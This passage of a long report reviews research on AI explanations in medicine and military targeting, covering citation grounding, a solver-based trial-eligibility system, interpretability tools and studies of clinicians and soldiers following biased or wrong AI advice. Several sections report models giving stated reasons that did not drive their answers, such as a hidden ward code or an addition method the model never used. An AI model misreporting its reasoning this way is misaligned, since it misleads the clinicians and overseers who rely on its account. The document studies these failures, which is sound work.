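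They also warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. However, repeated runs of a single model overlapped by only 3% to 13%, so the measure may have counted "heart defect" and "abnormal great vessel" as different reasons, which would make the models' reasons look more different than they are.

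### Reasons that the record supports

Developers can ask a language model to link each clinical claim to the note or test result it came from. A doctor can then open the source and catch an invented fever or a potassium result from the wrong patient. In a command post, each sentence of a recommendation could link to the intelligence report behind it.

A citation shows that the record supports a claim, but not that the claim drove the answer. In the earlier example, the model recommended a broad-spectrum antibiotic because of the admitting ward's code. Its explanation listed the temperature, blood pressure and white-cell count, which would all have correct citations, but never mentioned the code. A model can also base its answer on a claim that the record doesn't support. If it misreads "no history of diabetes" as a history of diabetes and chooses a drug accordingly, its stated reason is faithful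 but false, and the citation would help the doctor find the mistake.

Citations are useful even when nobody can establish that a model's stated reasons are the ones behind its recommendation, because a doctor needs the facts to be right. But checking citations cannot replace changing a fact and running the model again to see whether the recommendation changes.

### Taking the decision away from the language model

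Another remedy is to have a language model read the documents and a separate program make the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that uses this approach to decide whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial.

Suppose a trial admits adults with a kidney-function score of at least 60 who have never had chemotherapy. A patient's record lists an age of 65 and a kidney score of 45, and doesn't mention chemotherapy. A language model turns the trial's criteria into three logical conditions and searches the record for the information each one needs. It finds the age and kidney score. For chemotherapy, it applies a written policy on missing information, which in this case is to assume the patient has had none, and labels the value as an assumption. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and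 numerical conditions can all be true together, then finds that the patient is ineligible. A second calculation finds the smallest change that would reverse the decision, which is raising the kidney score to 60. The language model then puts the result into prose.

The researchers compared VERDICT with systems in which a language model makes the decision itself. They took patients whom these systems had rejected, had another language model edit the records so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer applied, and ran each system again. If the reasons were right and complete, the patient should now have qualified. The systems reversed their decisions in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. Asking one of them to list everything that would have to change raised its reversal rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%. With the same kind of prompt, the newer GPT-5 reversed 59.5% of its decisions, compared with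 65.0% for GPT-4.1.

This test removes all the stated reasons together, so it still works when either of two findings alone would support the diagnosis. It has a different weakness when the list of reasons is incomplete. If a patient fails three criteria and the system names two, correcting those two should leave the patient ineligible, even though both reasons were real. The incomplete list would still mislead the doctor about what the patient would need to join the trial. In addition, a clinician who checked a sample of the edits judged only about 80% of them valid.

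The system with the lowest rate, 26.6%, illustrates how reasons can be supported by a patient's record yet have little influence on the decision. Removing its reasons usually left its decision unchanged, but in a separate comparison a clinician gave it 4.25 out of 5 for how well its claims could be traced to the record. The two tests used different samples and slightly different prompts, so they are not strictly comparable.

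VERDICT is designed to reverse its decision every time its stated conditions change. This is proved for the logical version of the case, but the language model can still mistranslate a criterion or miss a line in the record. The researchers traced 59 decisions that differed from the reference answers and attributed 10 to mistranslation and 31 to assumptions about missing information. Such errors are easier to find because a reader can compare each condition with the original text. The language model could also introduce a mistake when it writes the final explanation.

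VERDICT did not lose accuracy by working this way. With GPT-4.1, its answers matched 90.2% of the reference answers on one set of 552 patient-trial pairs, compared with 87.9% for the best system that used only a language model. The clinician preferred its explanation to the 26.6% system's in 13 of 16 cases and called the other three ties. However, this comparison relied on one person's opinion of 16 cases and measured only how plausible the explanations seemed, and the patient records were synthetic.

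The method suits decisions with written criteria. In effect, it puts a language model in front of a readable model, much like the software for kidney disease that the FDA is willing to leave unregulated. A military version could check a proposed target against a no-strike list and a minimum distance from hospitals. The method would be harder to use for a diagnosis from a vague history or a choice between two plans of attack, because nobody has written down all the conditions that make one answer right.

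### Claims about tests nobody has done

A doctor who reads a risk estimate often wants to know whether another test would change it. In the dementia study from October 2026, Kamalov also checked the language models' claims about the hidden tests by restoring each result and rerunning the prediction model. A claim that a test would matter counted as correct if the predicted risk changed by at least 10 percentage points.

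| Instructions to the language model | Claims correct, three open-weight models | Claims correct, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tests not named | 38.7% | 16.8% |
| Missing tests named | 26.8% | 6.3% |
| Fixed template to fill in | 40.5% | 81.5% |
| Template, with claims checked against the prediction model | 69.4% | 99.9% |

The models erred in opposite directions. Across all four sets of instructions, the open-weight models wrote that a test would change the assessment in 71% of their claims, but it did so in 26% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that a test would make no difference in 76% of its claims, but it made a difference in 17% of cases. Neither kind of model could know whether a test would change the assessment, because its input did not include what the prediction model would do with the missing result.

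The check supplied that information, but only because Kamalov already had every patient's results. A memory clinic doesn't know what an amyloid scan would show until it does one, but it could run the prediction model on several possible results. The explanation might then read: "The risk is 40%. A positive scan would raise it to 60%, and a negative one would lower it to 25%." Those figures are invented, but software could calculate real ones, and the language model would only have to copy them.

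Naming the missing tests did help with simpler statements. The open-weight models' reports acknowledged 88% of missing tests, up from just under half, and the share of claims that cited a missing test as evidence fell from 2.1% to 0.1%. But naming the missing tests also led the smallest model to report missing tests when there were none. The template removed this error, probably because the model could write "none" in the relevant field.

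Automatic checking can also miss mistakes. A physician confirmed that 27 of 50 reports from the open-weight models contained a factual mistake about the patient or got the direction of an effect wrong, for example by writing that a result raised the risk when it had lowered it. The rule-based checker flagged none of them. It had recognised a claim about direction in only three of the reports, because the prose often conveyed direction through headings and lists. Another language model, which Kamalov used as a judge, found only two such mistakes in 4,228 claims by Claude Sonnet 5.5.

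A strong language model can therefore describe a table of attributions almost perfectly. But in this study, hidden tests were wrongly given credit in the table, so an accurate description would repeat the error. The more credit these tests received, the more often the open-weight models cited them as evidence and the less often the models were right about whether to order them.

### Reading the model's internals

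Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a model to try to avoid relying on its own account. One method produces an attribution graph, a diagram for a single prompt that shows how internal features contributed to one another and to the answer. A feature is a pattern of activity that seems to stand for something recognisable, such as a place or a disease. *Circuit Tracing* describes how researchers build these graphs by training a more readable replacement for parts of the network and tracing the calculation through it. The graph is therefore a post-hoc explanation too, and can be wrong wherever the replacement behaves differently from the original.

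*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but the model had not used it.

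They also gave the model the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked it for one more symptom to check for. It suggested disturbed vision. The graph showed features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the model had not written the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested a different symptom. This is better evidence of the model's reason than a written explanation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the effect. But the graphs take skilled people a long time to interpret, and the researchers found them satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

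The 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues offers a faster method called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the internal activity that tends to make the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. At a given layer it calculates:

word scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

Here *h* is the list of numbers representing the model's activity at that layer. *J* describes how small changes in those numbers affect the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts. *W* is the model's table for converting final-layer activity into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of words that the activity makes more likely, including words that the model never writes.

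Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a user who mentions taking a dangerous dose of a drug without realising the risk. "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear on the list while the model is still processing the message. In another example, researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared on the list, and replacing its pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. This change shows that the model used the concept, which could not be concluded just from seeing the word on the list.

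A further experiment helps explain how a model's stated reasons can fail to match its behaviour. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. It therefore used separate information to identify the language and to write in it. A model might similarly report that it had considered a patient's kidney function when it had chosen the dose on some other basis.

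The lens would miss that other route if the route worked automatically. When the researchers removed the activity that the lens reads, multi-step reasoning dropped to almost nothing, but the model still recalled simple facts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It might therefore answer some of the exam questions in the study by Bolla and colleagues in a way that the lens would not show. The lens works best for concepts that have one-word names, and its lists don't show how the words relate. "Kidney", "dose" and "lower" might mean that poor kidney function called for a lower dose, or that the dose might lower kidney function. Some lists make no sense even to the researchers. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens could help flag suspicious behaviour, but they do not claim that it is enough to monitor a model.

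These methods are far from ready for use in a hospital ward or command post. An operator could not interpret an attribution graph in the time available, and an unexplained list of words might mislead more than a paragraph would. Researchers would first have to test the methods on the kinds of decision operators make, using cases where they had planted the real reason. For now the likely users are developers and testers, who could check before release whether a model that recommends antibiotics responds to infection or to the name of the ward. The methods require access to the model's internal activity, which a hospital or army that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have. Anthropic has published code that works on open-weight models, so an organisation running one on its own computers could try the lens itself.

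## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

The explanation shown next to a recommendation is usually a bar chart, a heat map or a paragraph of text, and few clinicians will ever see an attribution graph. Researchers have spent years testing how the common formats affect clinicians. Some studies measure whether clinicians trust the system or find the explanation useful, and others measure how far clinicians move towards the recommendation. Fewer measure whether clinicians decide correctly more often, because that requires knowing the right answer.

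### Trust and influence

Explanations seem to have only a small effect on people's trust in AI, although developers often promote them as a way to build it. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies of AI systems in general and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust, which means differences in explainability account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the relationship moderate in their abstract, but it is weak on the paper's own scale. The results varied more between studies than chance would explain, so the average may not apply to a particular hospital system.

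Doctors' opinions of an explanation may also have little to do with how they respond to it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) showed each of 86 intensive-care doctors 16 sepsis cases on a computer. For each case, the doctor chose an hourly dose of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI system's suggested doses, or those suggested doses with a list of the inputs that had most influenced them.

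In a study of sepsis treatment by Nagendran and colleagues, an AI suggestion without an explanation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed without advice. With an explanation, the shift was 85 ml an hour. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with or without the explanation. Senior doctors rated the explanations 1.97 out of 5 for usefulness and the others rated them 2.22, but these ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that doctors' own reports are a valid way to assess explanations. They could not test whether the advice improved treatment, because nobody knows the best doses in sepsis.

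Clinicians can also agree with only part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and Levin (2023) gave 24 intensive-care clinicians an AI system's advice on real sepsis cases. According to HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs*, each clinician thought aloud while working through four cases. Explanations generally raised their confidence in the system. Some clinicians ignored the advice or relied on it, but many followed one part and rejected or delayed another, which the researchers call negotiation. For example, a doctor might start the recommended vasopressor but wait an hour before giving more fluid. A study that records only whether advice was accepted or rejected would miss this partial agreement.

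### When the recommendation is wrong

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) used invented patients and answers agreed by experts, so it could measure whether clinicians' decisions were correct. Five senior specialists in psychiatric drugs scored 24 antidepressants for each of five patients, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. The researchers then asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose a drug in 17 scenarios. Five scenarios came without advice, and the other 12 came with recommendations that were right twice as often as they were wrong.

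Some recommendations had no explanation, and some had a placebo statement that they were based on the patient's diagnosis codes. Others came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model, or with prescribing rules written by experts, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice | Usefulness rating (out of 5) with wrong advice |
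|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 3.38 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 3.36 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 | 3.48 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 | 3.36 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it, although they would have scored 0.667 by accepting every recommendation. Correct advice produced no clear gain, and wrong advice lowered the average score to 0.299. The drop was largest when the wrong drug came with facts from the patient's history, the explanation clinicians rated most useful. The differences between explanations could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that such facts worsen decisions, but it does suggest that clinicians cannot rely on them to reveal a bad recommendation.

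The researchers had simulated the recommendations, so there was no model for the explanations to describe, and the experiment could test only plausible explanations, not faithful ones. It also casts doubt on the idea that knowing more about the technology is enough. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% of those with no familiarity. More familiar clinicians were more confident and rated the advice as more useful, but made worse drug choices.

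In a 2023 JAMA study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations of real models, some of which they had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had to say whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing to fail. They diagnosed two patients without a model and six with a model's estimates. Three of those estimates came from a standard model and three from a biased one, such as a model that gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the chest X-ray the model had used.

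Without a model's help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. The heat maps therefore reduced the loss by about 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have undone more than half the loss or added slightly to it. A larger study would be needed to tell.

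When a model used age as a shortcut, these heat maps highlighted features such as low bone density, which is common in people over 80 and has nothing to do with pneumonia. So clinicians could see evidence of the real fault and still follow the advice. People can also pick up a bias from an algorithm. In *Just Following AI Orders* (2022), clinicians and lay people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. Their unaided decisions showed no racial bias, but a biased algorithm's recommendations led them to call the police more often for African Americans.

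Explanations look more helpful in experiments that leave out wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the advice was correct, as its authors acknowledge. In such a study, anything that makes clinicians follow the advice more often will also make them more accurate.

The evidence on medical images is also thin. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found a low risk of bias in only eight of its studies (15.7%). In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, then with a heat map too. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Another of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians,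 who rated heat maps highly for trust and clarity, but it did not measure their decisions.

### Advice from language models

Text can give a reason, which a heat map cannot, but access to a language model does not automatically help doctors. *CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not clearly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with their usual resources.

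Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one scan, and asked them to write down a diagnosis. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

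| | Single diagnosis | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy (first answer) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| How often they followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| How often they followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The researchers report ranges because they counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. It was 7.2 points larger than the gain from a single diagnosis, and the researchers credit the reasoning with helping radiologists spot the model's errors.

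The last row supports that account only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. Part of the gain came simply from better advice, since GPT-4 gave one more right answer in 20 when asked to reason step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases where the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, accuracy was 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning, and the benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant. They argue that this excludes the cases where advice mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the reasoning. The benefit may well be real, but the experiment does not establish its cause.

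Radiologists' decisions depended little on whether an explanation was correct. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they accepted it in 90.8% of cases if the reasoning was sound and 94.0% if it contained errors. These were different cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that radiologists were mainly judging the diagnosis. They also rated the three formats about equally helpful. A hospital that relied on those ratings to choose a format would have missed a 12-point gain with one and a strong tendency to follow errors with another.

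GPT-4 is an old model by 2026, and a newer one would make different mistakes. The experiment also tested whether the written reasoning was medically correct, not whether it was faithful.

### Why explanations seldom expose a mistake

Clinicians may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Nagendran and colleagues describe an earlier experiment outside medicine in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, even a poor one, and poor explanations worked as well as good ones. The radiologists' willingness to accept a diagnosis with faulty reasoning fits this pattern.

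Lack of time is another possible cause. The intensive-care doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment spent 83 seconds on a patient when the AI's doses came with an explanation and 79 seconds without one. Four extra seconds is hardly enough to read a list of inputs, let alone compare it with the patient's chart.

But doctors may not check explanations even when they have time. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 38 doctors worked without a time limit in a simulated ward, with a mannequin, a bedside chart and a screen showing AI advice. Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of them. These doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, but they did not look more at the four explanations on that screen, the chart or the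 patient's monitor. They had already chosen their own doses, so they could reject an extreme suggestion by comparing it with their own.

A third difficulty is that many explanations show which parts of the input a model used but not why they mattered. To benefit from the heat maps in the pneumonia experiment, a clinician had to notice that the bones were highlighted, connect bone density with age, and conclude that the model was using old age as a sign of pneumonia. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased, so they had little reason to look for such bias. The researchers thought that a text description might work better.

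Ranked lists of inputs have the same problem. Several doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment complained that the listed inputs made no physiological sense. The model might have made a mistake or found a pattern doctors don't know about, and a doctor can't tell which from the list.

### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

One way to guard against over-reliance is to hide the recommendation until the clinician has made a decision. Festor and colleagues had each doctor examine the patient and prescribe before seeing the AI's doses, then let the doctor revise the prescription. They also asked whether the doctor would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The 92% figure in the paper's abstract also includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that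 the senior doctor would have stepped in.

The doctors did far better than the clinicians who saw biased pneumonia estimates, but the unsafe doses were extreme and so probably easier to catch. The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. In total, they would have stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 44 of the 152 safe ones. Every doctor prescribed first and had explanations available, so the study cannot show whether either helped.

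Deciding before seeing the system's advice may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. A doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis is harder to sway, whether the advice is right or wrong. A hospital would have to measure both effects with its own staff and weigh them according to how often its system is right.

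### Offering options and evidence on both sides

Another approach is to make the advice less directive, so that clinicians do more of the reasoning. The FDA tends toward this approach, preferring a list of options to a single instruction. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) also treat AI output as material for a doctor's own reasoning, and point out that a highly accurate system can still fail to improve decisions.

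Two trials from 2026 raise doubts about whether less directive advice is safer. Radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses followed a wrong first choice far more often than those who saw only one diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. However, GPT-4's first answer was wrong in seven cases with the list and five with the single diagnosis, so the groups did not face the same errors.

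*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the second trial, which involved 228 American critical-care physicians. Each made six difficult decisions with one of three kinds of advice from a system known to perform poorly in complex cases. Physicians who saw a plain recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those who received less prescriptive advice. Always following the recommendations would have been right only 31.8% of the time.

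This result is more encouraging than that of the antidepressant experiment, because these physicians did better than the weak advice they received instead of performing worse because of it. The researchers think a plain recommendation prompted the physicians to reconsider their own assessment. Perhaps a definite proposal is easier to argue with than a set of considerations. But the advice may not have helped, since physicians working alone might also have beaten 31.8%.

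Software can also set out the evidence for and against its own conclusion. CHORAL, a system Koh and colleagues described in November 2026, does this for psychiatric follow-up. It uses data on sleep, movement and phone use to estimate how a patient will be doing in about two weeks. Separate language-model agents assess depression, anxiety, stress and sleep, and another combines their assessments. The screen shows where the assessments differ, with the evidence on each side.

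Koh and colleagues had 22 psychiatry clinicians review four cases each, two with CHORAL and two with a version in which a single agent did all the work. On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated CHORAL higher for helping them identify other interpretations (5.41 versus 4.25), find grounds to challenge the system (5.07 versus 4.45), and tell what to rely on from what to verify (5.11 versus 4.61). All three differences were statistically significant. There was no clear difference in the ratings for help with setting follow-up priorities or for the perceived risk of an inappropriate judgement.

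These ratings are good evidence that the clinicians felt better able to question the system. But the researchers did not score the clinicians' own judgements or show them what later happened to the patients, so we cannot tell whether the clinicians questioned the forecasts that were wrong. When CHORAL warned that someone who was currently well would deteriorate, it was right only 29% of the time. Koh and colleagues say that the ratings do not demonstrate well-calibrated reliance. In a follow-up study, researchers could use the same cases, ask clinicians for their own forecasts before and after seeing the display, and compare both with what happened.

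Explanations may also reassure clinicians more than they should. One clinician interviewed would probably not read every exchange between the agents, but felt more comfortable knowing that the answer had been "checked from several angles". All the agents ran on the same underlying model, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Clinicians also said they could use the extra text before an appointment but would struggle to read it during one.

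### Testing instead of explaining

Some writers conclude that medicine should worry less about explanations and more about validation, or testing a system on patients whose data was not used to develop it. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have always used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. He argued that medical theories are often wrong, so careful evidence that a treatment or model works is a better guide than an explanation of how it works.

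In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called it "a false hope" to expect current explanation methods to support decisions about individual patients, and recommended thorough validation instead. Experiments published since then mostly support their criticism of explanations. Doctors also seem to value testing more than explanations. Participants in a study by Nagendran and colleagues rated the usefulness of explanations at about 2 out of 5, but the importance of randomised-trial evidence at 3.33.

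Validation has caught a serious fault in a model that doctors were already using. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model meant to warn of sepsis early. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on the records of about 38,000 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the figures Epic had reported. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

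A later test helped explain the weakness. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before patients received treatment or tests. It may therefore have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, like the antibiotic order in the simplified sepsis alert. A list of influential inputs might have led someone to suspect this sooner, but it took a test to measure how little accuracy remained without those signs. The testers also had to choose the right cut-off time, because testing on complete records would have overstated the model's accuracy.

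The main objection to relying on validation is that it measures average accuracy, while a doctor treats one patient. Suppose a model is right for 900 of 1,000 trial patients, but for only four of the 20 patients in the trial who have a transplanted kidney. A doctor who relies on the 90% figure when treating a transplant patient will be badly misled. Testers can report results for separate groups, as the FDA recommends, but they have to think of the group first and find enough patients in it.

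Testing a system on past patient records sometimes reveals its faults. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues checked their sepsis system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. Other faults can go undetected however much a system is tested on past records. Such testing would have missed the asthma rule in the pneumonia project, because the rule was true of the recorded patients.

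The objection is sound, but an explanation may not alert the doctor to an exception. In these experiments, explanations seldom did so reliably, even when they pointed to the fault. The doctor with the transplant patient already knows what is unusual about the case, but would find it useful to know whether the model took the transplant into account and how many such patients were in the trial. A developer could supply both facts without explaining the rest of the calculation, but none of these experiments tested whether that would lead to better decisions.

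## What explanations do to military decisions

In 2017 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a four-year programme called Explainable AI. It aimed to build models that people could follow, without giving up much accuracy, and to help users understand, appropriately trust and manage them. The second aim meant testing explanations on people.

### What DARPA's programme found

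DARPA set its research teams two kinds of problem. In the first, an intelligence analyst used software to pick out relevant items from large collections of images, video and other data. In the second, an operator had to decide how far to rely on an autonomous system, such as a simulated drone. The teams gave explanations to some users but not others, and measured whether users were satisfied, did the task better, trusted the system to the right degree and could predict what it would do. Of these measures, prediction is the best test of whether an explanation is faithful, because users who can predict a system have learned something true about it, and they can like an explanation without learning anything true.

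In their retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021), David Gunning, the programme's first manager, and three colleagues concluded that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. The effort of reading an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, and no single kind of explanation suited every user.

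The finding about wrong answers is more encouraging than the clinical experiments, in which explanations seldom exposed bad advice, but many of the programme's participants were crowd workers. Druce and colleagues, who worked on one of the projects, also reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) that people formed wildly wrong ideas of how an AI worked and were slow to give them up.

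### Approving strikes in a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (July 2026) reports two experiments in which Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* appears to set out the plan for the same project. Participants would assess intelligence about a target from either an AI system or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective.

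Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Giving participants more detailed information "eliminated the gap". The paper's abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), more cautiously states that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion to AI and led to more thoughtful evaluation of its recommendations.

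The meaning of this result depends on what those features were. A reader commenting on the Schneier post says the strike scenarios in the second experiment showed three points of source data, which fits Shereshevsky's phrase "more detailed information". If that description is right, the experiment tested disclosure of the model's inputs, not its reasoning. An officer whose screen lists a phone intercept, a drone sighting and an address can check each item, but does not learn whether the address alone would have produced the recommendation. As another commenter pointed out, the officer also cannot tell whether the system used a fourth item that the screen leaves out.

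The experiments compared how often people approved strikes but had no correct answer to score each decision against, so more approvals do not necessarily mean better judgement. If the extra detail led officers to approve four more strikes in every 20, those could be lawful attacks that they had been wrong to hold back from, or they could be mistakes. According to the same reader, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy also approved more strikes, which is not a sign of better judgement.

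The lack of a correct answer also limits what the study can show about automation bias. Officers who approved too many of the strikes that each source recommended would be over-relying on the AI, even if they trusted the human analysts more. If the AI were less accurate than the analysts, reluctance to follow it would be sensible. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but adds that this is a single study with clear limitations. The study is still useful evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will accept whatever a machine proposes.

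### An identification task with right answers

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants' decisions could be scored. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had to judge by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden.

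In most rounds an adviser then gave an identification, and the cadet could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

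In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. In a second analysis, which included only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience of AI caused the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this.

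Another possibility is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, little better than chance, and people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, though five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The paper's second main result is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but there are too many trials for that to be right. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four-ninths of those rounds included AI advice, which gives about 524 trials with advice. The analysis contains 516, so it must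 include almost all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

If the advice was correct in about half of those 516 trials, the 229 supposed rejections make up nearly nine-tenths of the trials with correct advice. For all of them to be real rejections, cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer almost every time the advice was correct. In most of these cases, the cadet had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that few cadets followed wrong advice, but little evidence of how many refused good advice.

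None of the participants received an explanation of the advice. The cadets responded to the sentence about testing, changing 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference (6.5% and 6.1%). Paying attention to testing is sensible if the claim is true, but in this experiment the claim was uninformative because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, whatever the description. A supplier might therefore persuade officers to trust a system by telling them it had been thoroughly tested, without showing them any results.

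The study has other limits. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets contacted completed the survey, and none had yet served as an officer. Members of the public had done the task three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The design also couldn't detect errors of omission.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. They trusted it more when it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, and was subject to some human control and international oversight. The survey measured attitudes towards imagined systems, and an officer who values oversight in a questionnaire may still approve a recommendation too quickly at work.

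### Labels that made no difference

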